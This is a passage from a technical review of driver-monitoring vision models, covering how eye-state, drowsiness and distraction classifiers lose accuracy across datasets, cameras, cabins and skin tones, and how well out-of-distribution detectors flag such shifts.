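| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.978 | 0.631 | 2% | 11% | 30% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.777 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
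| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.963 | 0.639 | 9% | 13% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.555 | 9% | 23% | 13% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 11% | 81% | 1% |

On MRL Eye, no network classified more than about 1% of closed eyes as open. ShuffleNetV2 kept that figure at 1% on RT-BENE, but only because it classified most frames as blinks. Of the frames it labelled as blinks, 5% were blinks, which gives an F1 of 0.097 for blinks. It recognised 19% of open frames, for an F1 of 0.316. The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.207, compared with 0.49 for a program that always answers "open".

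A drowsiness monitor gives needless warnings when it classifies an alert driver's open eyes as closed, but it can miss sleepiness, which is unsafe, when it classifies closed eyes as open. Models with similar Macro-F1 scores can differ in how often they make this second error. On RT-BENE, RepViT and EfficientFormer have nearly the same Macro-F1, but RepViT missed 18% of blinks and EfficientFormer missed 30%.

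Results on MRL Eye were a poor guide to results on RT-BENE. MobileNetV3 ranked first on the five MRL Eye test people but fourth on RT-BENE. ShuffleNetV2 failed worst on RT-BENE, although a developer would have chosen it based on scores from the six people used to decide when to stop training.

Changing the 0.5 threshold would not have fixed ShuffleNetV2's results on RT-BENE. On MRL Eye, the model gave a randomly chosen open eye a higher open-eye probability than a randomly chosen closed one 99.8% of the time. On RT-BENE, it ranked open frames above blinks only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeiT-Tiny did so 98% of the time on RT-BENE.

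### Several things changed at once

Florez-Zela notes that the collections also differ in camera type, lighting, head pose, how often each label occurs, and what the label for eyes that are not open means, so these losses cannot be attributed to new people alone. In MRL Eye that label means a closed eye, while in RT-BENE it marks a frame from a blink. The relation between image and correct label may therefore have changed along with the images, in which case this is not a pure covariate shift.

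The change in how often each label occurs has a large effect on Macro-F1. Closed eyes make up 86% of the MRL Eye test images, but blinks make up only 4% of the RT-BENE frames. When blinks are that rare, even a small share of misclassified open frames can outnumber the real blinks and sharply reduce the precision of the blink label. If ShuffleNetV2 had the same error rate for each class on RT-BENE as on MRL Eye, its Macro-F1 would still have fallen from 0.957 to about 0.69. DeiT-Tiny's would have fallen from 0.975 to about 0.90.

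Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two recalls, doesn't depend on the mix of labels. It fell from 0.94 to 0.59 for ShuffleNetV2 and from 0.98 to 0.92 for DeiT-Tiny. ShuffleNetV2's loss is still severe, but DeiT-Tiny's is much milder than its loss in Macro-F1.

Florez-Zela also removed the colour from the RT-BENE images, keeping the people, frames and labels the same. On the 11 people in this comparison, ShuffleNetV2's Macro-F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.67 and MobileNetV3's from 0.55 to 0.78, while DeiT-Tiny's barely changed. He cautions that a grey image does not simulate a near-infrared one. But a large part of ShuffleNetV2's failure was clearly related to colour rather than to whose eyes were in the picture.

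Another test added mild random noise to the MRL Eye test images but kept the same people and labels, so it was a covariate shift without a population shift. MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye in the noisy images as closed, while DeiT-Tiny's Macro-F1 fell only from 0.975 to 0.969.

The original test on MRL Eye comes closest to isolating a population shift, because the five people were new but the collection was the same. All six networks did well. But five people are far too few to represent a country's drivers, and Florez-Zela says that his error margins describe those five and do not estimate a wider population. He also trained each network only once per setting, so some of the differences between networks may come from chance in the training.

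### Retraining on the new collection

The obvious fix is to train on people from the new collection. Florez-Zela set aside three of the 14 people in RT-BENE to decide when to stop training and divided the other 11 into three test groups. For each group, he trained the networks on the seven or eight people outside it, starting again from ImageNet weights, so the retrained networks kept nothing from MRL Eye. The comparison is therefore between networks trained on 26 people from MRL Eye and networks trained on seven or eight people from RT-BENE.

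| Network | Macro-F1 without retraining | Without retraining, colour removed | Retrained on RT-BENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

ShuffleNetV2 gained the most from retraining, 0.481. The gains for EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 were also larger than the error margins. DeiT-Tiny and RepViT scored slightly lower after retraining, but the drops could be due to chance. For five of the six networks, removing the colour worked at least as well as retraining. A carmaker that saw accuracy fall in a new market could easily blame the drivers and pay for new recordings when the cause was a camera setting.

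Retraining also changed which errors the networks made. ShuffleNetV2 had classified 77% of these 11 people's open frames as blinks, and after retraining it misclassified only 7%. But the share of blinks it classified as open rose from 1.6% to 12.3%. It made about 52,000 fewer errors on open frames and about 310 more on blinks. Some increase in missed blinks was unavoidable, because a network that classifies most frames as blinks misses very few. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet showed the same shift on a smaller scale, although EfficientNet's increase in missed blinks was within the margin of error. If missed closures are the more serious error, the developer has to set the decision threshold again after retraining and can't rely on the higher Macro-F1.

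Before comparing the results, Florez-Zela set two requirements for a usable network. It had to process a pair of eyes within 33.3 milliseconds 95% of the time on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. The retrained networks also had to pass a safety-related screen on RT-BENE images that he had degraded in 21 ways with noise, motion blur and changes in brightness. In all 21 cases, a network had to recognise at least half of the frames in each class and not give nearly every frame the same label.

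None of the networks passed the safety-related screen. ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV3 were fast enough, at 12.7 and 23.6 milliseconds, but under severe noise ShuffleNetV2 classified every open-eye frame as a blink and MobileNetV3 misclassified 82% of them. DeiT-Tiny came closest to passing, but it recognised only 31% of blinks in its worst case and needed 52.7 milliseconds.

The rule against collapse flags any network that gives one label to 95% or more of the frames. Since 96% of these frames show open eyes, even a perfect classifier would break the rule. This doesn't affect the outcome, because all six networks also fell below the limit of one half. Florez-Zela presents the screen as a way of comparing networks, not as a safety certificate. A network that recognises 51% of closed eyes in bad conditions would pass the screen but still be of little use in a car.

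### New viewpoints, vehicles and lighting

The *100-Driver* dataset (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates some of the changes that RT-BENE mixes together. It has more than 470,000 images of 100 people, recorded in five vehicles with four cameras at once, and each image is labelled with one of 22 classes, including normal driving. With the data split by driver, and the same vehicles and camera in training and testing, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 77.3% of daytime side-camera images of new drivers.

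Because the four cameras filmed the same moments, Wang and colleagues could change the viewpoint while keeping the drivers, cabins and activities the same. They tested on images from the second camera, in front of the driver. A ResNet-50 trained on that camera classified 68% of the images correctly, and one trained on the neighbouring front-left camera classified 50% correctly. The 18-point drop is therefore due to the change in viewpoint. Accuracy fell further as the angle between the training and test cameras widened.

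Accuracy fell more when the type of vehicle changed. With the front-left camera, a network trained in sedans classified 36.2% of images correctly in SUVs and 5.2% in a van. Guessing among the 22 classes would give 4.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network did better in SUVs because their interiors are similar to those of sedans. Accuracy also fell when the car model changed.

Wang and colleagues report very poor results at night from networks trained on daytime images. The daytime images are in colour and the night images are near-infrared, so darkness and camera type changed together. A separate ResNet-50 trained on night images reached 74.1% from the side camera, about three points below its daytime figure. Night images are therefore only slightly harder in themselves, and most of the loss came from training on one kind of image and testing on another.

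They also found a cheaper alternative to relabelling, called domain adaptation. It trains a network on labelled images from the old setting and unlabelled images from the new one, typically by making the two sets of embeddings similar. With labelled day images and unlabelled night images, the two best methods performed nearly as well as a network trained on labelled night images, and sometimes better. A carmaker would still need recordings from the new setting, but not necessarily a label for each frame.

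The dataset covers people aged 20 to 60 with varying driving experience. Wang and colleagues did not investigate whether accuracy differs by age or experience, and they list this as a limitation. Their experiments provide much more evidence about new cameras and cabins than about new kinds of driver.

More recent work on the same images has reduced the viewpoint problem only for some cameras. Celona and colleagues designed a network that discards information about the viewpoint, and tested it on one left-out camera at a time. In daylight, it correctly classified 62.5% of images from the unseen front camera, which has training cameras on both sides, but 11.3% from the unseen side camera. A network with seven times as many parameters correctly classified 24.1% from the side camera. Discarding viewpoint information added about five points on average over the same network without this feature,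 far less than the gap between easy and hard viewpoints.

The network trained without any side views was between 8% and 11% accurate on three other datasets, all filmed from the side. Guessing among the ten classes in those datasets would give about the same accuracy.

Switching datasets reduces accuracy less when the camera viewpoint stays similar. In *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested networks across two of those datasets: State Farm, from a public competition, and one from the American University in Cairo. A ResNet-50 trained on the Cairo images classified 62% of State Farm images correctly, and one trained on State Farm classified 41% of Cairo images correctly. Adding 100-Driver to the Cairo training images raised accuracy on State Farm from 62% to 76%.

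Duan and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the cabin background. Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the model's prediction, often highlight windows, mirrors and the control panel. The maps suggest that the background matters, but the people changed along with the cabins, so some of the losses may come from the new people.

Two later studies use Drive&Act, a collection of driver videos from several cameras and sensor types. Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025), in *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*, adapted a network to a new viewpoint and a new sensor together. They report almost 50% higher accuracy than a method that prepares only for new viewpoints, but at most 5% higher than methods that use domain adaptation alone. As in the 100-Driver result, most of the benefit seems to come from having images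 of the new setting.

*Multi-modal Video Representation Alignment for Robust Self-supervised Driver Distraction Detection* (2026) describes a network that trains on data from several sensors and then runs on one infrared camera. On viewpoints missing from its infrared training data, it outperformed the method it builds on by up to 5.9%. Neither study deliberately varies the driver population.

### How random splits leak drivers into the test set

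Many published accuracy figures for driver monitors are far higher than these. *C-DIRA* (Inoshita, 2025) reports 99.5% accuracy on State Farm for MobileNetV3-small, a network for low-cost hardware. The figure is high partly because Inoshita split the images at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The paper acknowledges that the same drivers may appear in all three sets.

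A random split of the State Farm dataset will almost certainly put images of every driver in the training set. The dataset has 22,424 labelled images, and *PQ-DAF* (Sun and Song, 2025) reports 26 drivers, an average of about 860 images each.

If the images come from video, the training and test sets share more than faces. Consecutive frames are nearly identical and usually have the same label. Each of a test frame's two neighbours has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that neither is there is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. For the other 96% of test frames, the network has already trained on an almost identical picture with the correct label. It can score well by memorising that the man in the blue shirt with his elbow at a certain height was texting, which doesn't help it classify a new driver.

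Duan and colleagues tested the same type of network on State Farm after training it on other collections. Its accuracy was 44% when trained on the Cairo images and 65% when 100-Driver was added. The cars and cameras also changed, so the gap between these scores and 99.5% does not measure leakage. To isolate the leakage, a researcher would have to train the same network twice on one collection, once with a random split and once with a subject-disjoint split.

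Inoshita says the split was random because State Farm has no driver identifiers. But *Vision-Language Models can Identify Distracted Driver Behavior from Naturalistic Videos* (2023) lists State Farm among four datasets chosen because they identify each driver, and calls testing on drivers left out of training crucial.

As a substitute for driver labels, Inoshita grouped the images into 30 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and held out one cluster at a time. This is stricter than a random split, but the same driver may appear in two clusters, for example after leaning back or moving from sun into shade. The network could then be tested on a driver it had seen in training. Splitting by the identifiers would prevent this.

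## Drowsiness detectors tested on darker-skinned drivers

The people in the test set of a subject-disjoint split come from the same collection as those in the training set and tend to resemble them. In South Africa, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) tested drowsiness detectors on a population that the training data barely covered. In *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, they note that many cars with these detectors reach African countries as imports, and that about 81% of South Africans identify as black. Their study and the later ones below measure changes in accuracy, but none of them ran an OOD detector.

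### The 2019 test

Ngxande and colleagues trained models on three public collections.

| Collection | People | Images | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTHU | 18 for training, 4 for evaluation | people pretending to drive, by day and night, with and without glasses | drowsy, normal or sleepy |
| DROZY | 14, of whom 11 are women | videos of about ten minutes | Karolinska Sleepiness Scale score |
| CEW | about 2,423 | photographs from the internet | eyes open or closed |

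All three include light-skinned people. Only CEW includes dark-skinned people, and not many.

The researchers started from three networks, VGG-Face, VGG and ResNet, that were already trained on large image collections. They used the existing layers to extract features and trained new final layers to classify each face as awake or drowsy. On images held out from the training collections, accuracy ranged from 85.3% to 98.7%.

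The researchers then tested the models on 30,348 images from online videos of South African faces, with skin tones from dark to light. The models trained on NTHU and DROZY scored about 50%, while the CEW model scored only slightly lower than before.

Ngxande and colleagues conclude that the NTHU and DROZY models were guessing, but accuracy alone can't distinguish guessing from calling every face awake. Both would score 50% if half the faces were awake. In a car, a model that guessed would give alarms at random, while one that called every face awake would never warn anyone.

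The 50% result is also weak evidence about skin tone, because the setting changed along with the people. NTHU and DROZY are recordings of volunteers, while the test images came from the internet. CEW's images also came from the internet, which may partly explain why its model did better. CEW also has over a hundred times as many people as either of the others, and its label can be judged from a single picture. The test set included lighter-skinned South Africans, but the paper reports only the overall accuracy. Separate scores for lighter and darker faces would have helped to isolate the effect of skin tone.

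### Finding a failing group without demographic labels

Ngxande and colleagues did not want to sort people into ethnic categories, which they regard as subjective and questionable. Instead, they arranged the faces by visual similarity and looked for areas where the model made errors:

1. Turn each image into a row of pixel values and subtract the average image.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, and keep the first two. Each face now has two coordinates.
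3. Lay an even grid over these coordinates and assign to each grid point the nearest face not yet used.
4. Colour each face by the model's error, |y − p|, where y is the correct label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability.

Darker-skinned faces ended up towards the top of the grid and lighter-skinned ones towards the bottom. The CEW model had good average accuracy, but its errors were mostly near the top.

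The researchers also made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a VGG-Face network trained on CEW. The network relied on facial features for all four lighter-skinned faces shown, but for only two of the four South African faces. Eight pictures are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest the model could fail on some faces because it doesn't rely on facial features.

The grid compares raw pixels, so its main direction of variation is probably brightness, and a light-skinned face in shadow could land among dark-skinned faces. Some of the errors near the top may come from poor lighting. Labelling skin tone by hand doesn't avoid this problem. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of software that reads emotions from faces, notes that lighting, sensors and annotator bias all affect skin-tone labels, and that the widely used Fitzpatrick scale is biased towards lighter skin. The grid's two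 coordinates are also too few to capture small differences such as eye shape or thin spectacle frames. The researchers judged the grid by eye and didn't report an error rate for the failing area.

*CIFA* (2026) describes a more systematic way to find the groups for which face analysis fails, though it needs the demographic labels that Ngxande and colleagues avoided. The method calculates accuracy, false positives and false negatives for each demographic group, each visual condition, and combinations of the two. The combinations matter because a model may work well overall for older drivers and for drivers in dim light, but fail for older drivers in dim light.

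### How an average hides a group

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their share of the test images. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Lighter-skinned drivers | Darker-skinned drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly classified | 8,640 (96%) | 550 (55%) | 9,190 (92%) |
| Frames of drowsy drivers | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
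| Drowsy frames classified as awake | 180 (4%) | 450 (90%) | 630 (13%) |

A developer who saw only the overall accuracy of 92% would probably be satisfied. Overall accuracy would still be 86% even if the model misclassified every frame of the smaller group. The group's accuracy of 55% also understates the danger, because all the errors are false negatives, and the system would give no warning in nine out of ten frames in which a darker-skinned driver was drowsy.

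The same arithmetic limits how widely the CEW model could have failed. If four-fifths of the test faces were dark-skinned, as in the South African population, a 20-point loss across all of them would have lowered the average by 16 points, but the actual drop was marginal. So either the model failed on only some dark-skinned people, or they made up a smaller share of the test set than of the population. Ngxande and colleagues refer to "certain dark-skinned individuals", which fits the first explanation.

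### Filling the gaps with generated faces

In a follow-up paper, *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) tried to repair these failures with artificial training images. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. Their generator took a real face and a target label, so it could turn an awake face into a drowsy one or the reverse. It was better at closing eyes than at opening them, and opening them left some images blurred.

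They assembled 1,500 validation faces, some from the three public collections and others that they had collected to represent African people. They used the similarity grid to find faces on which a ResNet model failed, picked the generated faces closest to them, and continued training on those. They did this seven times. (The printed sampling formula gives more weight to faces with small errors, but the text describes the opposite, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

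| Training and test images | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Generated faces, chosen at random; validation images | 74.7% | 80.9% |
| Generated faces, chosen where the model failed; validation images | 87.7% | 96.8% |
| Generated faces, chosen where the model failed; new test images | 85.3% | 91.6% |

Choosing faces based on the model's failures added about 16 points in the last round compared with choosing them at random. But the generated faces were based on the validation set, so the model had trained on altered versions of the people in that set. The 91.6% score on new images is more trustworthy. The paper gives no score for the original model that is clearly from the same new images, so the exact gain is unclear. It also doesn't report accuracy by group, although the grids for the retrained model show fewer errors among darker-skinned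 faces.

The experiment also didn't test a detector trained directly on the real African faces that the generator had access to. Those faces were not in the original training data, so some of the improvement may come from adding new people rather than from the generated images. Ngxande and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some images of every group and doesn't replace representative data.

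### A comparison within one collection

In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) tested one detector on a single dataset, RLDD, in which 60 people filmed themselves three times each, when they felt alert, less vigilant and drowsy. The detector uses a neural network to estimate drowsiness from the duration, size, speed and frequency of blinks. The published data do not include the participants' ethnicity or gender, so Grzelak and Brandao labelled both from the videos. Their totals matched those in the original publication.

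The detector's developers trained it several times and reported the version that did best on the test data. Grzelak and Brandao found that it classified 67.2% of videos correctly when they followed this procedure, and 59.4% when they chose the version by its training results instead. The table uses the second procedure, with counts calculated from the percentages. The last column gives accuracy when training excluded the whole group.

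| Group | People | Videos correctly classified | Accuracy with group left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 10 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 60.0% |
| Non-white Hispanic | 5 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 66.7% |
| Indo-Aryan and Dravidian | 30 | 51 of 90 (56.7%) | 58.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 8 | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 62.5% |
| East Asian | 7 | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 47.6% |
| Men | 51 | 88 of 153 (57.5%) | 56.2% |
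| Women | 9 | 19 of 27 (70.4%) | 81.5% |

The 16.7-point gap between Caucasian and Middle Eastern participants could be due to chance, because the groups were so small that four more correctly classified videos would have closed it.

The kinds of error differ more clearly between groups. The detector classified Middle Eastern participants as drowsy in seven of the eight videos in which they reported being only less vigilant. It did the same in about 20 of 30 such videos of Indo-Aryan and Dravidian participants, but in only two of ten of Caucasian participants. In a car, the first two groups would get more needless warnings. The detector also classified about three of 30 drowsy videos of Indo-Aryan and Dravidian participants as alert, which is the more dangerous error.

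Grzelak and Brandao conclude that the detector generalises poorly to groups absent from training. The results for East Asian participants support this, but for three of the seven groups, accuracy rose when the group was left out of training. A model trained only on the nine women did almost as well on men as the models trained on both men and women. Ethnicity and gender therefore don't reliably predict where this detector fails.

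Specific features, such as substantial facial hair, shaded eyes or dark skin, may matter more. Grzelak and Brandao found at least one of these in 24 of the men. Men also touched their faces often, which caused the software to miss blinks. Groups may also differ in how they judge their own sleepiness, in which case some of the apparent errors come from the labels. The videos show people looking at screens, mostly indoors, whereas drivers move their heads more.

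### Who takes part in drowsiness studies

The test groups are small because the field's datasets are small. In *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction*, Perkins, Sitaula and colleagues (2021) reviewed 126 studies of drowsiness detection using cameras, body sensors, vehicle signals or combinations of these. Burke, who co-authored the South African studies, also co-authored the review.

- **Ethnicity:** Most studies used participants of a single ethnicity, and many did not report it.
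- **Gender:** Only 52 of the 126 studies reported how many men and women took part.
- **Age:** In studies that reported an average age, the median was about 28 or 29. Of the 46 that reported the age of their oldest participant, 22 had nobody over 40.
- **Eyewear:** Only 47% of the studies that used cameras reported including people with glasses. About two-thirds of Australians wear prescription glasses at least some of the time.

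Many of the 126 studies had fewer than 20 participants, and almost all excluded people with sleep disorders, who are more likely to be drowsy at the wheel. Only 15 included data from real roads.

Evidence on the effect of age is contradictory. Perkins and colleagues cite one system that worked better for people over 40 and another that worked worse for older people. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on people in their twenties will fail on pensioners, or that it will fail in a particular way.

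NTHU has been described as the most diverse of the available datasets, though some researchers have questioned how well models trained on it generalise. It includes footage of people wearing glasses, wearing sunglasses and in the dark, but it has only 22 people, and filming the same person in five conditions does little to prepare a model for a different face.

### More recent tests

The drowsiness studies above date from 2019 to 2021 and cover the models and datasets of that period, not the monitors in new cars in 2026. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a driver monitor's accuracy by skin tone, age, eye shape, glasses or face covering. Carmakers may have run such tests privately.

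The closest recent study concerns gaze estimation, which distraction monitors rely on, but it uses general images instead of cabin recordings. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) trained five gaze estimators on the Gaze360 dataset. They assigned ethnicity and gender labels with a face-classification model, then had a person check them. Only about 7% of the frames show people labelled Afro-American.

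On Gaze360, all five estimators had average errors 0.8 to 1.5 degrees larger for Afro-American people than for Caucasian people. Under the EU distraction rule, a difference this size would matter mainly for gazes close to the 30-degree boundary.

On a second dataset, GazeCapture, errors grew for both groups. For four of the estimators, they rose from 10–12 degrees to 16–21 degrees. The gap between the groups also widened for three of these four, reaching 4.4 degrees for one. The fifth estimator had errors of around 40 degrees and did worse on Caucasian people. For all five, errors differed more between datasets than between groups.

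Akgül and colleagues' significance tests overstate the certainty of these gaps, because they treat frames of the same person as independent. Balancing the training data by repeating images of under-represented groups reduced one estimator's gap on Gaze360 from 1.5 to 1.1 degrees, but increased another's from 0.8 to 1.5. Akgül and colleagues suggest that if low contrast or poor lighting makes the eyes hard to see, repeating the images adds no information.

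Eye shape can cause similar problems for systems that measure how far the eyes are open. *Multi-Index Driver Drowsiness Detection Method Based on Driver’s Facial Recognition* describes a device that sets a separate eye aspect ratio threshold for each person. This ratio is roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width. The thresholds ranged from 0.17 to 0.28, so no single value would have suited everyone.

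Some resources for better testing already exist. The *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has an appendix on accessories that block the camera's view of the driver. Biometric Update's *Drowsy drivers to get AI assisted safety prompts* describes iCarB, a dataset recorded in cars with 200 people, half of them women, aged from 18 to over 60 and covering every skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. However, its makers designed it for recognising drivers, so researchers would need to add suitable labels or make new recordings to test drowsiness detection.

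## Whether detectors notice a change in the people pictured

The accuracy losses on new cabins, new cameras and darker-skinned drivers don't show whether an OOD detector would have flagged those drivers. A limited search found no study that fits a detector on one population of drivers and reports how many drivers or frames from another population it flags. The miss rate under population shift is therefore unknown for driver monitors.

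Unpublished data may be part of the reason. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers evaluated nearly all the inattention-detection algorithms it covers on their own unpublished datasets, which they often didn't fully describe. Outsiders can't rerun these tests with an out-of-distribution detector added, or break down the results by the drivers' traits.

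The closest evidence comes from a gate that its developers tested on six new people in a driving simulator and from an experiment on photographs of faces at different ages.

### A gate tested on six new drivers

*Driver Anomaly Detection* (Köpüklü, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that separates normal driving from anything else a driver might do. For the recordings, 31 people sat in the cockpit of a real BMW and drove in a computer game projected in front of it. One camera filmed from the front and another from above, each recording infrared images and depth. The training recordings show 25 people, with about 550 minutes of normal driving and 100 minutes of eight distracting actions such as phoning and drinking. The test recordings show the other six people, with 88 minutes of normal driving and 45 minutes of 24 distracting actions, 16 of which do not appear in the training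 recordings.

Training pulls the embeddings of normal-driving clips together and pushes those of distracting actions away. The gate scores a new clip by its average cosine similarity to all the normal training clips and flags the clip when the score is too low.

Combining the scores from both cameras and both kinds of image gave an AUROC of 0.966. At a threshold of 0.81, the gate classified 92.3% of the test footage correctly. It missed 13% of the distracting actions that had appeared in training and 17% of the new ones.

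Together with the recording times, these figures imply that the gate flagged about 4% of the normal driving of the six new people. This suggests that a new face and body in the same seat are usually not enough to trigger it, but it isn't a measurement of population shift, for several reasons:

- The threshold is the one that gave the highest accuracy, apparently on the test recordings themselves. A carmaker would have to fix it before meeting the new drivers.
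- There is no matching figure for new footage of the 25 training drivers, so it's unclear whether 4% is higher than usual.
- Köpüklü and colleagues don't break the results down by driver, so the flags could all come from one person.
- The description of the dataset gives no ages or other traits, so nothing indicates that the six people differ as a group from the 25.

The gate's purpose also conflicts with detecting a population shift. It should accept normal driving by anyone, so flagging a new driver who is driving normally counts as an error.

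Köpüklü and colleagues tested how performance depends on the number of drivers. They kept all the distracting actions in the training data and varied how many of the 25 people supplied normal driving. Using depth images from both cameras, AUROC was 0.85 with five drivers, 0.88 with 15, 0.94 with 20 and 0.96 with all 25. Going from 20 to 25 still helped, so 25 people were probably too few to cover the variety of normal driving. But each added driver also brought more footage, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A researcher could separate them by comparing 100 minutes of normal driving from five people with 100 minutes from 25.

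Later researchers who use these recordings test on the same six people. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Detecting Anomalous Driving Behaviours from Multimodal Videos* (2021), for instance, describes the same split, with 25 people for training and six for testing.

### New passengers counted as ordinary

Some researchers have tested detectors on new cabins while treating new people as in-distribution. In *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022) used computer-generated images of a car's rear seats. They trained a network to recognise which seats were occupied on 250 images per class, all of adults in one model of car. Their in-distribution test images show other adults in the same car, and their OOD images come from a Tesla.

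They compared detectors that look for disagreement between repeated predictions. The standard one, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network 20 times, each time with a random third of its units switched off, and averages the class probabilities p_1 to p_C. The score is the entropy of that average,

H(p) = −(1/log C) × the sum of p_c log p_c over all C classes,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when the classes share it equally. The new method uses an autoencoder to rebuild each image twice before classifying it. Images close to the training data should settle on a similar result in every run, while unfamiliar images may drift towards different classes.

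At a threshold that accepted 95% of the images of new adults in the familiar car, Monte Carlo dropout missed 94% of the Tesla images, about as many as random flagging would miss. The new method missed 58%. The Tesla images also include more combinations of occupants, so the cabin wasn't the only change.

Because the threshold is set on images of people who were absent from training, the test can't show whether the detector scores new people as unusual. A gate that flagged nearly all of them at its original threshold would get the same AUROC and FPR95 as one that flagged none, if both ranked the test images in the same order. Accepting new adults is reasonable for a seat-occupancy system, but a similar test for drivers would hide whether the detector flags new people, which is what matters here.

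### Detectors tested on faces of other ages

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, changed an attribute of the people directly. Their term covers shifts in which some property of the data, such as a person's age or the year of a text, moves away from the training data while the set of labels stays the same. They trained a classifier on each of three datasets:

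- **Faces.** A network learned to tell male from female faces using 1,282 photographs of 26-year-olds. The shifted images show people aged 25 down to one.
- **Book reviews.** A network learned to tell positive from negative reviews using 24,000 reviews that customers posted on Amazon in 2005. The shifted reviews date from 2006 to 2014. They became shorter over the years and used more adjectives.
- **X-rays.** A network learned to tell boys' hands from girls' using 3,000 X-rays of children aged 10 to 12. Park and colleagues then varied the brightness, from completely black to 4.5 times the original.

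The comparison covered three main detectors, two of them confidence-based. Maximum softmax probability is the probability the network assigns to its top class, and a low value marks an input as unusual. ODIN alters the image slightly to raise that probability, and divides the network's raw class scores by 1,000 before turning them into probabilities. The third detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from the image's embedding, taken just before the network's final layers, to the nearest class mean. None of the three was tuned on shifted examples. The table gives AUROC at a large shift in each dataset, averaged over five training runs.

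| Shift | Maximum probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, from age 26 to age 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Reviews, from 2005 to 2014 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| X-rays, four times as bright | 0.83 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

No detector worked well on all three. For the reviews, both confidence scores had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning the network was usually more confident about a review from 2014 than about one from 2005.

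The face results are the most relevant to driver monitoring. The next table gives miss rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of the faces of 26-year-olds. A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would miss 95%. The last column shows results for Mahalanobis distance on a network that Park and colleagues trained differently, as described below.

| Age of the people pictured | Maximum probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, modified training |
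|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| 17–18 | 90% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| 15–16 | 85% | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| 9–11 | 81% | 76% | 96% | 74% |
| 1 | 87% | 53% | 95% | 54% |

With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis gate flagged one-year-olds no more often than 26-year-olds, although the two groups are easy to tell apart. ODIN did better, but it still missed about half of the one-year-olds despite an AUROC of 0.91.

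Only the rows for 17 and over show people who might hold a driving licence. In this range, all the detectors were close to useless. The highest AUROC at 17–18 in any of Park and colleagues' comparisons, which include several other methods, was 0.62. They tested no ages above 26, so their results don't show how a detector fitted on young adults would respond to pensioners.

These images are also photographs of faces, not frames from a fixed cabin camera. Pictures of babies may differ from pictures of adults in framing and lighting as well as in age. The detectors mostly failed even though any such differences could have made the change easier to detect.

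Park and colleagues report accuracy only on the original distributions, where the face classifier correctly identified the sex of 94.6% of 26-year-olds. It probably did much worse on babies, whose faces offer few clues to their sex, but without accuracy figures for younger people it's impossible to say how many of the missed images were also misclassified.

The X-ray results show that a gate with a good AUROC can still behave inconsistently between training runs at a fixed threshold. On black images, the maximum-probability gate had an AUROC of 0.94 but an average miss rate of 60%. All black images are identical, so in any one run the gate must flag either all of them or none. The spread across the five runs is consistent with it flagging all of them in two runs and none in the other three. Small changes in brightness were hard to detect in every run. The Mahalanobis gate missed 92% of X-rays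 that were 20% brighter than usual.

### Where the shifted inputs land

Park and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the position of the shifted inputs' embeddings. In a two-dimensional plot, the embeddings moved into the space between the male and female clusters as the people in the photographs got younger, though most still overlapped with the clusters. The classifier became less confident because the faces were close to its decision boundary, where it switches from one answer to the other. But the distance to the nearest class mean barely grew, because a face that moves away from one class moves towards the other.

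The reviews moved away from both the reference data and the decision boundary, so distance and confidence both rose. The X-rays moved towards the decision boundary and the outer edge of the clusters, so a score based on either distance or confidence could detect them.

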